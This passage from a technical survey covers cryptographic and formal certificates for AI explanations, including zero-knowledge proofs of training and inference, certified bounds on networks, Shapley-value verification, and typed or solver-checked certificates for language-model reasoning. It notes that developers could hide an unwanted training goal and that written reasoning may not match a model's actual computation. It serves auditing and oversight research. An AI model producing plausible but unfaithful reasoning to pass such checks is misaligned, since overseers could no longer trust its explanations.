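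At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 training steps for an image network with ten million parameters would take about ten days. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger models because it covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Its proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The proof doesn't cover how the original weights were produced, so a developer could have put the unwanted behaviour there.

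For lenders, decision trees may be more relevant than language models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Two of the researchers work at the bank JPMorgan.

zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model performs on an auditor's test data, not how the model was trained, despite its name. The auditor first chooses a performance measure and an acceptable range. The developer then commits to the model, and only afterward does the auditor reveal the test data. The developer therefore cannot tune the model to the test. The developer proves the model's result on those data, and the auditor checks that it falls within the range. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took, because the proof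 covers only forward passes. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

Such a proof cannot rule out a hidden training goal, because the relation leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates. It may still be more useful to a regulator than a proof of training, because the auditor can choose to measure the difference between the model's losses on two groups of people. A large difference would be evidence of unequal treatment, even if the model's explanations looked harmless.

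A full proof of training would not rule out all manipulation either. The committed data might be biased or invented. The bank could also train many models honestly, with different random starting points, and commit to the one whose explanations it liked best. To prevent that, a regulator would have to fix the data and the source of randomness before training began. A proof of training also would not make LIME more accurate, since an honestly trained network can still depend on combinations of features that a linear formula misses.

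ZkAudit comes closest to joining the two kinds of proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed data and weights. That function could in principle be an explanation method, though this would take a lot of computation for large models.

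### Proving the value of training data

Explanations can also point to training data instead of features. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of hospitals that sells patient data to a drug company through a marketplace for $1 million. The marketplace operator divides the money according to how much each hospital's data helps the buyer. The operator could move 5% of the payment from a small rural hospital to a large client, and nobody else could detect it because privacy rules keep others from seeing the records.

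The usual way to divide the money is the Shapley value, which SHAP applies to features. A participant's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when it joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a model is 50% accurate without any hospital data, 70% with data from hospital A, 60% with data from hospital B and 80% with both. A adds 20 points whether it joins first or second, and B adds 10 either way, so A should get two thirds of the money.

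The exact calculation would require retraining the model on exponentially many combinations of the N training examples. A common shortcut replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case based on the most similar training examples. The calculation then has an exact formula, but the formula requires computing the distance between every training example and every test example and then sorting the distances. Both steps take a lot of computation to prove.

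ZK-Value avoids the distances by sorting examples into buckets. It draws several random directions and records whether each example points along or against each one. Examples with the same results for every direction share a bucket. Two examples 18 degrees apart get the same result for one direction 90% of the time, and for all of three directions about 73% of the time. At 60 degrees, the figure for three directions falls to about 30%. ZK-Value repeats the process with several sets of directions to reduce chance effects. It calculates the Shapley values from the number of examples in each bucket, so the proof only needs to cover these counts.

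Across 12 datasets, the quality of these values was within 0.033 of the exact nearest-neighbour version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Generating a proof took seconds to minutes, 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than earlier specialised methods, and checking one took under 4.6 seconds. The providers and the buyer commit to their data first, so the marketplace cannot calculate the payments from other data.

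This proof has limits similar to those of the LIME proof. It shows only that the marketplace applied an agreed formula to the committed data. The formula measures how much the data would help a simple bucket-based classifier, but the buyer's model might benefit from different examples. The proof would also be just as valid if a hospital committed to invented records.

### SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals

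Few other explanation methods have reached this stage. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) presents proofs that class activation maps for small image networks were computed correctly. These maps highlight the parts of an image that raised the score of the chosen category. In the paper's example, a network examines satellite pictures to decide whether a reforestation project has earned carbon credits, and a blockchain program pays them out. If somebody disputes the decision, a human jury sees the map along with a proof that it was computed correctly. In its basic form, the map is a weighted sum of activations the network has already computed, so it requires one forward pass, while LIME requires hundreds. However, the map accounts only for the network's last step and shows little about how the earlier layers produced those activations.

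As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of SHAP, gradients (how fast the output changes with each feature) or counterfactual explanations for a secret model. This is somewhat surprising, since most of the components exist.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) checks SHAP using secure computation, in which several servers calculate jointly without any server seeing the secret data. It uses Kernel-SHAP, which, like LIME, runs the model on altered inputs and fits a linear formula. This fit has no penalty for large weights, so the answer can be calculated directly from a formula in which only the model's outputs are secret. A zero-knowledge proof could multiply those outputs by a public table of numbers and would not need the duality gap. The result would only approximate the true SHAP values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on the true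 values.

Computing gradients requires a backward pass, and zkLoRA can already prove that this pass was run correctly for models with billions of parameters. Proving how the output changes with each input feature would use much the same steps.

Counterfactual explanations should be the easiest to prove. A proof that the bank would have approved the applicant if her debts had been lower needs only the two forward passes described earlier, whereas ExpProof needs 301. A counterfactual is also closer to what the Court of Justice suggested, though the bank could still choose a convenient one that doesn't mention her district.

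## Proving bounds on how accurate an explanation is

A bank can run LIME correctly, prove that it did, and still send out a formula that disagrees with its network on many similar applications. A more useful certificate would prove a bound on the error itself, for example by showing that the formula and the network disagree on less than 1% of such applications. The bank could establish this by testing a random sample, which works for any model. It could also prove a bound that holds for every input in some region. This guarantee is stronger, but so far the method works only for fairly small networks.

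### Testing a random sample

Suppose the bank commits to its network and publishes an explanation, and someone else then draws n random applications. The bank proves the network's output on each, and the customer checks whether the explanation predicted it. If the explanation is wrong about a share p of applications, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A perfect result therefore rules out, at confidence 1 − d, any failure rate p for which

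(1 − p)^n ≤ d.

Passing all n = 300 independent tests rules out failure rates of about 1% or more with 95% confidence (d = 0.05), since an explanation with a 1% failure rate would pass them all with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, proving a LIME explanation with 300 samples took about a minute for a small network trained on loan data, so 300 tests should be practical for a bank.

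An explanation that fails on 1% of applications still passes all 300 tests about one time in twenty. If the bank could try twenty such explanations with fresh samples, it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. It could make millions of attempts in private if the random choices came from hashing its own messages, as in the Fiat-Shamir method. Reducing the chance of success to 2^−100 per attempt would require about 6,900 tests.

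A public source of randomness avoids most of this problem. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using a lottery draw or a random beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. The draw must come after the owner has fixed the model and the claim, and each claim should get only one draw.

The limit on p holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose an explanation is wrong for every applicant from one small district, who make up 0.5% of the population, and right for everyone else. It passes 300 tests with probability 22%, and the certificate is then correct, because the overall failure rate is below 1%. A regulator could require a separate set of tests for each district, but this takes many more samples unless the regulator can draw applicants from a chosen district directly.

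Artificial applications are easier to obtain than real ones, but they may not resemble those from the bank's customers. Couteau and colleagues warn that generated data can misrepresent a population, especially its rarer members, and their protocols do not certify that the distribution of the generated data is close to that of the population.

Requiring every test to pass is also too strict for most explanations, which are only approximately right. The bank might instead run its network on 10,000 random applications, commit to the answers, and report that the explanation was wrong on 2% of them. If the explanation was actually wrong on 3% of them, at least 100 of the committed answers must be false. An auditor who then checks 300 answers at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one.

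Let g be the gap between the failure rate the owner claims and the rate the auditor must be able to reject. Couteau and colleagues show that, with this approach, the owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations of the model but the auditor needs only about 1/g, and they prove that neither number can be much smaller. With real data, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² samples, even though it evaluates the model on only a few of them. Their auditor can query the model directly. For a secret network, the bank could instead answer each query with a proof of inference, which would take 300 proofs rather than 10,000 in the example above.

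Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use sampling to estimate and certify an explanation's stability, which is how reliably the prediction stays the same when features outside the explanation are added back. Their method works with any way of choosing the features, and they tested it on image and language tasks. Earlier certificates often gave overly cautious guarantees and needed heavily smoothed models, whose outputs change less when the input changes.

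### Bounding a network's output

A bank can avoid the gaps between samples by calculating limits that hold for all inputs in a region. The basic method, bound propagation, is easiest to see with a single ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Take

h = max(0, 2 × x1 − x2),

and let x1 be anything from 1 to 2 and x2 anything from 1 to 3. The sum is smallest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, where it is −1, and largest at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where it is 3. So h must lie between 0 and 3. The next layer takes these limits as its input ranges, and so on up to the output. If the highest possible score is below the bank's threshold, the network refuses every application in the region.

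These limits can be much too wide because the method treats the units as independent. In network B from earlier, the hidden units are max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x1 − x2), and the output is their sum. When x1 is 1 and x2 varies from 0 to 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method allows any output from 0 to 2. But the first unit equals x2 and the second equals 1 − x2, so the output is always 1.

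CROWN, a widely used method, avoids this error by keeping the limits as linear formulas in the inputs. When it adds x2 and 1 − x2, the x2 terms cancel and leave exactly 1, so a prover can show that x2 makes no difference to the output without trying every value of x2.

CROWN is less exact when a unit's sum can be either positive or negative, because no single straight line matches the bend in the ReLU. It then encloses the unit between two lines. In the first example, where the sum z runs from −1 to 3, these are

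z ≤ h ≤ 0.75 × (z + 1).

At z = 0, the true value of h is 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. Such errors can build up over many layers and tend to be larger when the inputs vary more. An honest bank may therefore be unable to prove a true claim. Exact methods exist, but they quickly become impractical as networks grow.

### Provably sufficient features

Researchers can use bound propagation to certify sufficient sets of features for networks with too many inputs to check one by one. They usually require the output to stay the same only within a stated region. The bank approves scores of at least 10, and the applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 30 scores 5 because her district lowers her score from 15. For her, the region might let income and debts each vary by up to 3 and let the district change freely.

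Her score can rise to at most 8 if only her income or only her debts vary, but it can reach 11 if both vary and 15 if only her district varies. A sufficient explanation of her refusal must therefore include her district and either her income or her debts.

Sufficient sets are harder to abuse than LIME weights or counterfactuals because the bank cannot leave out the district. This holds only if the region of inputs lets the district change, so a regulator should choose the region. The bank can still choose whether to mention income or debts.

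The set of all features is always sufficient, so a useful explanation should also be minimal, which means that removing any one feature would make it insufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a standard way to find such a set. The algorithm starts with every feature and tries removing each in turn, keeping a feature only if the set is no longer provably sufficient without it. The result can depend on the order. For this applicant, trying to remove income first leaves debts and district, while trying to remove debts first leaves income and district.

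An image can have thousands of features, so removing them one at a time is slow. Testing each separately and then removing all those that seem irrelevant is unsafe, as the example of income and debts shows. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) instead uses CROWN's linear bounds to remove many features at once. It adds up how much each free feature could reduce the margin by which the network reached its decision. The applicant is 5 points below the threshold, and income and debts can each add 3. Freeing one still leaves her at least 2 points short, but freeing both could put her 1 point over. Finding the largest set of features whose total effect fits within the margin is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

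Boumazouza and colleagues used this method to produce the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet classifying CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten categories), where exact methods are impractical. Because CROWN's bounds are loose, the explanations may include unnecessary features. The researchers estimate how many by searching for altered images that prove particular features necessary, and can run a slower, exact method on the remaining features.

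### Exact Shapley values

The same kind of bounds can certify feature weights. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, with the features joining one at a time like the hospitals in the earlier example. Features that have not yet joined are set to zero or to values from a background dataset. 25 features have about 34 million subsets, so most software only estimates the Shapley values.

VeriSHAP, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP*, avoids evaluating every subset by dividing them into groups and bounding a feature's contribution within each. If group B carries a share Λ_B of the total weight and the contribution within it lies between L_B and U_B, then the Shapley value φ satisfies

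Σ Λ_B × L_B ≤ φ ≤ Σ Λ_B × U_B.

The first unit of network B, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), is a small example. At the input (1, 1), with missing features set to zero, adding x1 raises the output by 0 if x2 is missing and by 1 if x2 is present. Before any splitting, VeriSHAP can only bound this contribution between 0 and 1, so the bounds on φ are also 0 and 1. It then splits the subsets according to whether they contain x2. The contribution is exactly 0 in the group without x2 and exactly 1 in the group with it. Each group has half the weight, so φ is exactly 0.5.

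On larger networks, VeriSHAP keeps splitting groups until the bounds are tight enough. On a single GPU, it found exact values in 20 seconds for a network trained on German credit data and in 316 seconds for one with 25 features. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, it bounded each value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but ran out of time or memory before reaching 1%. It failed completely on three datasets with fewer features.

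Exact values can be easier to compute for image networks. VeriSHAP divided pictures of handwritten digits into 64 squares, which gives 2^64 subsets, and still found the exact values for one picture in 34 seconds, because the network's output was the same for a great many subsets. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how long the calculation takes. Exact values do not remove the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

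### Checking attributions without recomputing them

Some explanations take so much computation that a customer could not recompute them even with full access to the model. Data attribution, which scores each training example by its influence on the output, is an extreme case. The most direct method retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula to the results. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) mentions a project that trained three million small image networks for this purpose.

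A customer could check the scores by retraining on a few hundred random subsets and measuring the formula's average squared error. But a low error does not show that the scores are fair. If a company pays people according to their scores, it could halve every score, save half the money and still have an error low enough to pass. An error of 0.22 might look acceptable even if the best possible formula had an error of 0.022. Karchmer and colleagues therefore certify that

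error of the published scores − error of the best possible scores ≤ ε.

The customer does not know the best possible scores, but an algorithm published by Saunshi and colleagues in 2022 can estimate the error of those scores without finding them. It compares models trained on overlapping subsets of the training data. As the overlap shrinks, the effects of individual examples fade more slowly than the effects of combinations of examples, so the algorithm can estimate how much of the variation a linear formula could capture.

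A customer who runs this algorithm alone must retrain the model on the order of 1/ε³ times. Karchmer and colleagues reduce this to about 1/ε² by giving some of the work to the company. The customer sends one message, the company replies, and the customer checks a random sample of the company's work. The number of retrainings does not depend on the number of training examples, and the guarantee holds even if the company cheats with unlimited computing power. However, the customer needs the training data, and almost no one can retrain a large language model even once.

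The protocol also covers scores for parts of a network, such as attention heads. Each random subset is then a set of parts to leave running, while the rest are set to constant values. Each test takes a forward pass instead of a training run, which makes the protocol much more practical. A bank with a secret network could supply proofs of these forward passes instead of having the customer run them.

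But scores can be nearly optimal and still useless. In the earlier example, where the decision depends on whether income and the requested loan move in the same direction, the best linear formula always predicts 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. This formula would qualify for the certificate because no linear formula does better. The certificate should therefore include the actual error as well as the gap.

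### Keeping the network secret

Most formal methods assume that the verifier can read the network's weights. PANDA, published in August 2026, combines CROWN with cryptographic proofs so that the weights can stay hidden. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses PANDA to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the network's decision. The paper also applies PANDA to fairness, the related requirement that characteristics such as race and gender not affect the output.

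As ExpProof does with LIME, PANDA leaves the search for a good solution outside the proof. The prover runs CROWN normally, then commits to the weights and all the bounds, and proves that the bounds are consistent with the weights. For the ReLU unit above, the prover must show that the upper line equals 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3, and that the lower line is one of the permitted ones.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh are harder because a line has to stay above the whole curve, and checking sample points could miss a crossing between them. Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. They use a single condition that works whether or not those two places fall inside the range, because revealing which case holds would give the verifier information about the hidden weights.

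| Task | Network | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | two hidden layers, 8 and 2 ReLU units | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| Risk level of medical queries | two layers, 128 ReLU units per hidden layer | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits | four layers, 1,024 ReLU units per hidden layer | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits | four layers, 1,024 tanh units per hidden layer | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

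The digit networks in the table have 2.9 million parameters, and the prover used a single processor core. Running CROWN on them without a proof takes less than half a second. FairProof, an earlier system for private proofs of fairness, handles networks with only about 100 parameters, and its proving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

PANDA's current code is not zero-knowledge because Zhong and colleagues, for simplicity, used versions of the protocols that do not hide the weights. They estimate that the hiding versions would increase proving time by a small constant factor. They also have not proved that the bounds remain valid after rounding to integers, so a rounding error could make a false claim pass. In their tests, PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had certified, but its bounds differed from CROWN's by 6.3% on the tanh network in the table and by 12.6% on the income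 network, where they used a coarser integer format.

Another 2026 system, Azkaban, tracks rounding errors so that the guarantee provably holds despite them, though its proofs are larger and take longer to produce. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses secure two-party computation, which also hides the customer's input from the model's owner. But according to Zhong and colleagues, that method assumes the owner follows the protocol, so it does not protect against a bank that cheats.

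### What a private proof for explanations would need

Like SHAP, sufficient sets of features still appear to lack a published zero-knowledge proof for secret networks as of December 2026.

Sufficiency looks like the easier case to prove. PANDA currently lets every input feature vary by the same amount ε. To prove sufficiency, the bank would set this amount to zero for the features it names and use the regulator's ranges for the others. These ranges are public, so the rest of the proof could stay much the same. However, PANDA was tested on small changes to an input, while a sufficiency proof might let a feature take any value, which could make the bounds too loose to prove sufficiency.

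The bank could prove minimality with one forward pass for each feature it names. Suppose it tells the applicant that her debts and her district led to the refusal. It can show that her debts are needed by proving that its network would approve an applicant from the same district with an income of 48 and debts of 27. It can show that her district is needed by proving that the network would approve her actual income and debts in another district. The bank can keep both altered applications hidden, as long as the proof shows that they lie within the region and change only the permitted features.

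Shapley values would take much more computation because each group of subsets needs its own bounds. If a calculation used 1,000 groups and each took 35 seconds, as PANDA's proof for the small income network did, the total would be nearly ten hours. VeriSHAP's tests on tables of data also average the network's output over 100 background records, which would add more computation. The bank would have to commit to those records in advance, since different records can change the Shapley values.

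## Typed certificates for written reasoning

The certificates described so far cover numbers, such as feature weights and bounds, but a language model usually explains itself in words. A typed certificate lets a program check those words step by step. This check takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and does not require the model's weights. Reasoning that passes such a check also counts as faithful under a proposal from October 2025.

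### Statements as types

The proposal builds on the Curry-Howard correspondence, in which each statement corresponds to a type and a proof of the statement is a program that produces a value of that type. For example, "If A, then B" corresponds to the type A → B, and a program of that type turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Suppose A is "her debts exceed her income", B is "the loan is high-risk" and C is "the bank refuses". The bank's rules supply two programs, f of type A → B and g of type B → C. To prove "if A, then C", one can write the program that takes a proof a of A and returns

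g(f(a)).

A type checker accepts g(f(a)) without any information about loans, because f returns the type that g takes. It rejects f(g(a)), because g takes a proof of B and a is a proof of A. Lean checks mathematical proofs in this way.

A successful check proves more when the type is more specific. In Lean, the type can be the whole equation 6 × 20 + 67 = 187, so only a correct proof passes. In most programming languages, the type would be "integer", and a program that returned the wrong integer would also pass.

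### Typed Chain-of-Thought

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, applies the correspondence to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One of them describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and another 67 fruit scattered across it, and asks for the total. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-5 writes its solution in a fixed format that lists premises, operations and an answer. The premises here are 6, 20 and 67, each labelled as a count. The operations are 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187.
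2. A classifier assigns each step a rule, such as Compute-Mul or Compute-Add. It relies on simple text patterns and asks GPT-5 when these fail.
3. A program checks the types and units. For example, addition requires two numbers with the same unit.
4. The program builds a graph that links each number to the operations that use it, then looks for an unbroken path from the premises to the answer.
5. Thresholds on the results decide whether to accept the solution.

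The general criterion is

coverage ≥ α, valid steps ≥ β, and a path from premises to answer.

Coverage is the share of steps that the program can fit into the graph. A step is valid if its inputs meet the requirements of its rule. The raspberry solution passes because it has 100% coverage, all its steps are valid, its units are consistent, and its path has two steps.

GPT-5 solves each problem three times. The system gives the most common answer among the accepted solutions, or no answer if it accepts none. Perrier tests a relaxed gate, which requires a path and at least 30% valid steps, and a strict gate, which requires a higher share of valid steps and also valid units in at least 80% of the arithmetic. The paper gives that higher share as 50% in one place and 80% in another, where it also requires the numbers to be consistent. The reported results use 80%. Even that is lenient for something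 modelled on a proof, since one step in five can be invalid.

In another example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the problem asks for his total spending. The model labels the 60 as a count instead of an amount of money, so the unit check rejects 500 − 60 = 440 as dollars minus a count. Only half the operations then have valid units, and the solution fails the strict gate, although its answer of $940 is correct. The reasoning was sound and only the label was wrong, but Perrier presents this as faulty reasoning that a check of the answer would miss. The solution still counts as having an unbroken path, even though the path includes the rejected subtraction.

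The check can also miss mistakes. If the model had added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93 raspberries, every number would still be a count, every addition would be valid and the path would be complete. Like "integer" in the earlier comparison, the type "count" does not specify which count is correct. The rules can reject correct solutions too. Perrier's system forbids division by dollars, which rules out the obvious way to calculate how many $5 tickets someone can buy with $20.

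### Results on school arithmetic

Perrier reports results on 199 GSM8K problems:

| Method | Problems with an accepted solution | Correct answers, out of all 199 | Accuracy of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | not applicable | 19.6% | not applicable |
| Relaxed gate | 140 | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Strict gate | 112 | 54.3% | 91.6% |

Problems on which the system abstained count as errors. When it answered, it was right on about 139 of 140 problems with the relaxed gate and 108 of 112 with the strict one. Solutions that the strict gate rejected were right only 42.4% of the time, so the checks seem to separate good solutions from bad ones.

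The comparison with the baseline is much less informative because GPT-5 answers without any written reasoning in the baseline. The gain of 50 percentage points therefore combines the benefit of writing out the steps with the benefit of checking them. By 2024, leading models that could write out their reasoning scored about 95% on GSM8K, so the certified system abstains on many problems that an ordinary chain of thought would probably solve.

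Perrier also let all the solutions vote, whether or not they had passed, and accuracy fell to 35.7%. This comparison would better measure what certification adds, but the 35.7% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The accepted and rejected solutions total 1,200, although three for each of 199 problems would make 597. Of the 1,200, 63.5% were correct. At that average, with three solutions per problem, at least 45% of the problems would have two or more correct solutions, so a simple majority vote should do better than 35.7%. The figures may come from different sets of runs.

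### A check on the text alone

Perrier argues that a faithful explanation should correspond to a well-typed program that computes the answer. The raspberry program computes 187, but that does not show that GPT-5 found 187 by running anything like it. If a model recalled the answer from training and then wrote out a valid derivation, it would get the same certificate as a model that had multiplied and added.

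The certificate depends only on the question, the written steps and the answer. The relation it checks includes no weights or activations, so any two models that write the same text for the same question get the same result.

The check can also reject a faithful explanation, because the model's actual reasoning may be invalid. Suppose a bank's model added an applicant's number of late payments to her debts in euros and refused her because the total was too high. An accurate explanation would fail the unit check, while an invented one with consistent units would pass. A bank that published only certified explanations would therefore be selecting those with consistent units, whether or not they were faithful.

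Perrier offers two pieces of evidence for faithfulness. The first is that well-typed solutions are more often correct. But accuracy does not show where an answer came from, because a model that recalls an answer can also be correct. The second is that the typed programs resemble the model's ordinary written reasoning. They matched it fully in 43% of certified runs and by at least half in another 38%. But this compares two texts from the same model, and neither records its computation. In the remaining 19% of runs, the certified program differed substantially even from the written reasoning.

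Perrier concedes that the traces may not be "necessarily causally driving the underlying model per se". To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

The approach still has advantages. A loan applicant may care more about whether the stated calculation justifies the refusal than about what happened inside the network, and she can check a typed calculation herself. A failed check points to a particular step, which helps developers find mistakes. The system can also abstain when nothing passes the checks. Perrier's experiments cost only about $100 in total.

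Perrier suggests that the method could also apply to activations instead of text. If researchers could identify the activation that holds the 120 and show that the network adds 67 to it, a typed program could describe the actual computation. But the typed programs in Perrier's experiments came entirely from what GPT-5 wrote. BlockCert, a system for certifying mechanisms extracted from a network, starts from the network instead.

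### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

An older approach avoids some of this difficulty by building the system so that the answer has to come from the written steps. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) define a reasoning step as a set of selected statements and one inference from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the given context or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its selected statements.

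The system divides the work among several language models. The first receives the question and selects statements by their labels, so it cannot invent facts. The second draws an inference from the selected statements without access to the question, so it cannot skip the reasoning and go directly to the answer. A third turns the final inference into an answer, using little else but the list of options. The system answered 88.1% of questions correctly on a set of logic problems and 78.1% on a set of school science questions.

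The trace here is part of how the system reaches its answer. Creswell and Shanahan prove that the traces are valid if the inferences are, but the design does not guarantee that each inference is logical. A bigger problem for explanations is that the selection model is still opaque. In a lending system, it could select an applicant's debts because of her district, and the trace would show only the debts.

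An ordinary program can also do the final calculation. In Faithful CoT, which *Lie to Me* (2026) describes, a language model translates the question into code, and running the code produces the answer. Perrier's method could likewise ignore GPT-5's stated answer and run the typed program, so that the 187 would come from the program. This would not explain why GPT-5 chose to multiply 6 by 20, and *Lie to Me* points out that the approach does not work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code.

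### Translating reasoning into logic

Perrier's types cover only school arithmetic. Other systems translate each step into a richer formal language and check it with a theorem prover or solver. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver Z3 to do this for tax law, medicine and logic puzzles.

In one example, a model reasons about whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. It writes that Charlie is at most 18, which follows from the birth year only with an added rule about ages. The system prompts a language model for the missing premise, translates that premise into logic, and checks that it is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step now follows. The next step, that a child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the benefit rules, which set the limit at under 21. The system labels a step ungrounded if it cannot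 find suitable premises, contradictory if the step conflicts with earlier statements, and untranslatable if the step does not fit the formal language.

| Dataset | Reasoning that passes | Correct answers when it passes | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

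Passing is a good sign on logic puzzles but adds little for the biomedical questions, and most of the legal reasoning does not pass. The list of added premises may be as useful as the verdict, since a reader can reject a premise that the original reasoning left unstated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither the premises nor the translation is guaranteed to be correct.

A check may fail because the translation failed rather than because the argument is bad. *Prove What You Can* (2026) therefore leaves out any step its system cannot translate or prove and does not count it against the model. The share of steps that pass helps predict whether the answer is reliable.

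Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs next to its reasoning, but few compiled. They then switched to a format close to Perrier's, in which each step lists its rule, the earlier steps it depends on and its conclusion in formal logic. A prover checks every step. During training, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 if all steps pass and 0.3 otherwise.

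This training improves the soundness of the model's written reasoning, but it does not directly encourage accurate descriptions of the model's own computation. Chen and colleagues also note that the formal steps may not cover all of the written reasoning, so even a fully verified solution can contain a gap.

A strong prover can hide gaps in a written proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a text that derives b from a and then c from b. If the prover shows directly that c follows from a, the conclusion is safe, but both steps in the text may still be wrong. The system therefore breaks a proof into small units, such as a single calculation or a division into cases, and checks suspicious ones separately. It uses a result from Lean only if the formal statement is close enough in meaning to the written one.

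On 350 olympiad problems, this method correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. On university mathematics, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Breaking the text into units makes the certificate match the written argument more closely, but not the computation of the network that wrote it.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

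All these systems depend on an accurate translation of the written reasoning into formal language. *Safe* (2025) uses a language model to write a Lean theorem for each doubtful step and treats the step as correct if Lean can prove the theorem. But the model might write a true theorem that doesn't match the step. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that change the meaning of a problem without changing the solver's verdict. For instance, if a translation replaces "greater than" with "less than" and both versions have a solution, the solver reports the same result for each.

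Of 950 translations produced by language models, 260 had this fault. By construction, the solver's verdict is no better than chance at separating these faulty translations from correct ones. Singh and colleagues instead trained a language model to judge the translations. Given one correct and one faulty translation, it scores the correct one higher about 96% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the certificate then depends on another neural network's judgment.

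*HERMES* (2025) uses a different safeguard. It translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and asks a model whether the meaning is still the same. *FaithformBench* (2026) is a benchmark for translations of individual reasoning steps, and it includes Lean translations from four specialised models.

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a judge in *Magenta*. Their system solves a competition problem and writes the problem and its answer as a Lean statement. A language model judges whether the statement matches the problem before the system tries to prove it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, one version of the system produced 19 certificates, all with correct answers. Without the judge it produced 11, and 5 of them had wrong answers, although each proof was valid for its Lean statement. Leang and colleagues call the result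 a soft certificate because it rests on a language model's judgment that the statement matches the original problem.

With a small reasoning model, the system also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean checked the formal proofs, but the written solutions did not always support the same conclusions, so the researchers added another judge to compare the two. A valid formal proof therefore does not guarantee that its written explanation is complete.

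### Certificates that list their assumptions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes a more modest claim. Its framework aims to check only that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is true of the world. It treats the language model's outputs as unproved inputs and uses Lean to check the calculations that follow.

One kind of certificate compares an answer with the documents a system retrieved. Suppose a medical recommendation contains 20 equally important claims. The documents support 19 of them, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that it is safe for a patient with poor kidney function. A score that counts only supported claims would be 95%. Koomullil's certificate also measures the share of contradicted claims, here 5%, and blocks the answer if that share exceeds a threshold. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, it caught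 every contradiction the researcher inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of answers to catch every contradiction.

Lean verifies the sums and the comparison with the threshold, but language models divide the answer into claims and decide which documents contradict them. The certificate records these judgments as assumptions. An auditor can use Lean to list everything a proof depends on, including any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. The assumptions fall into four levels: Lean's own axioms, mathematical results not yet fully formalised, cryptographic assumptions, and judgments by models or people. Koomullil expects later work to prove the second and third levels, but not the fourth.

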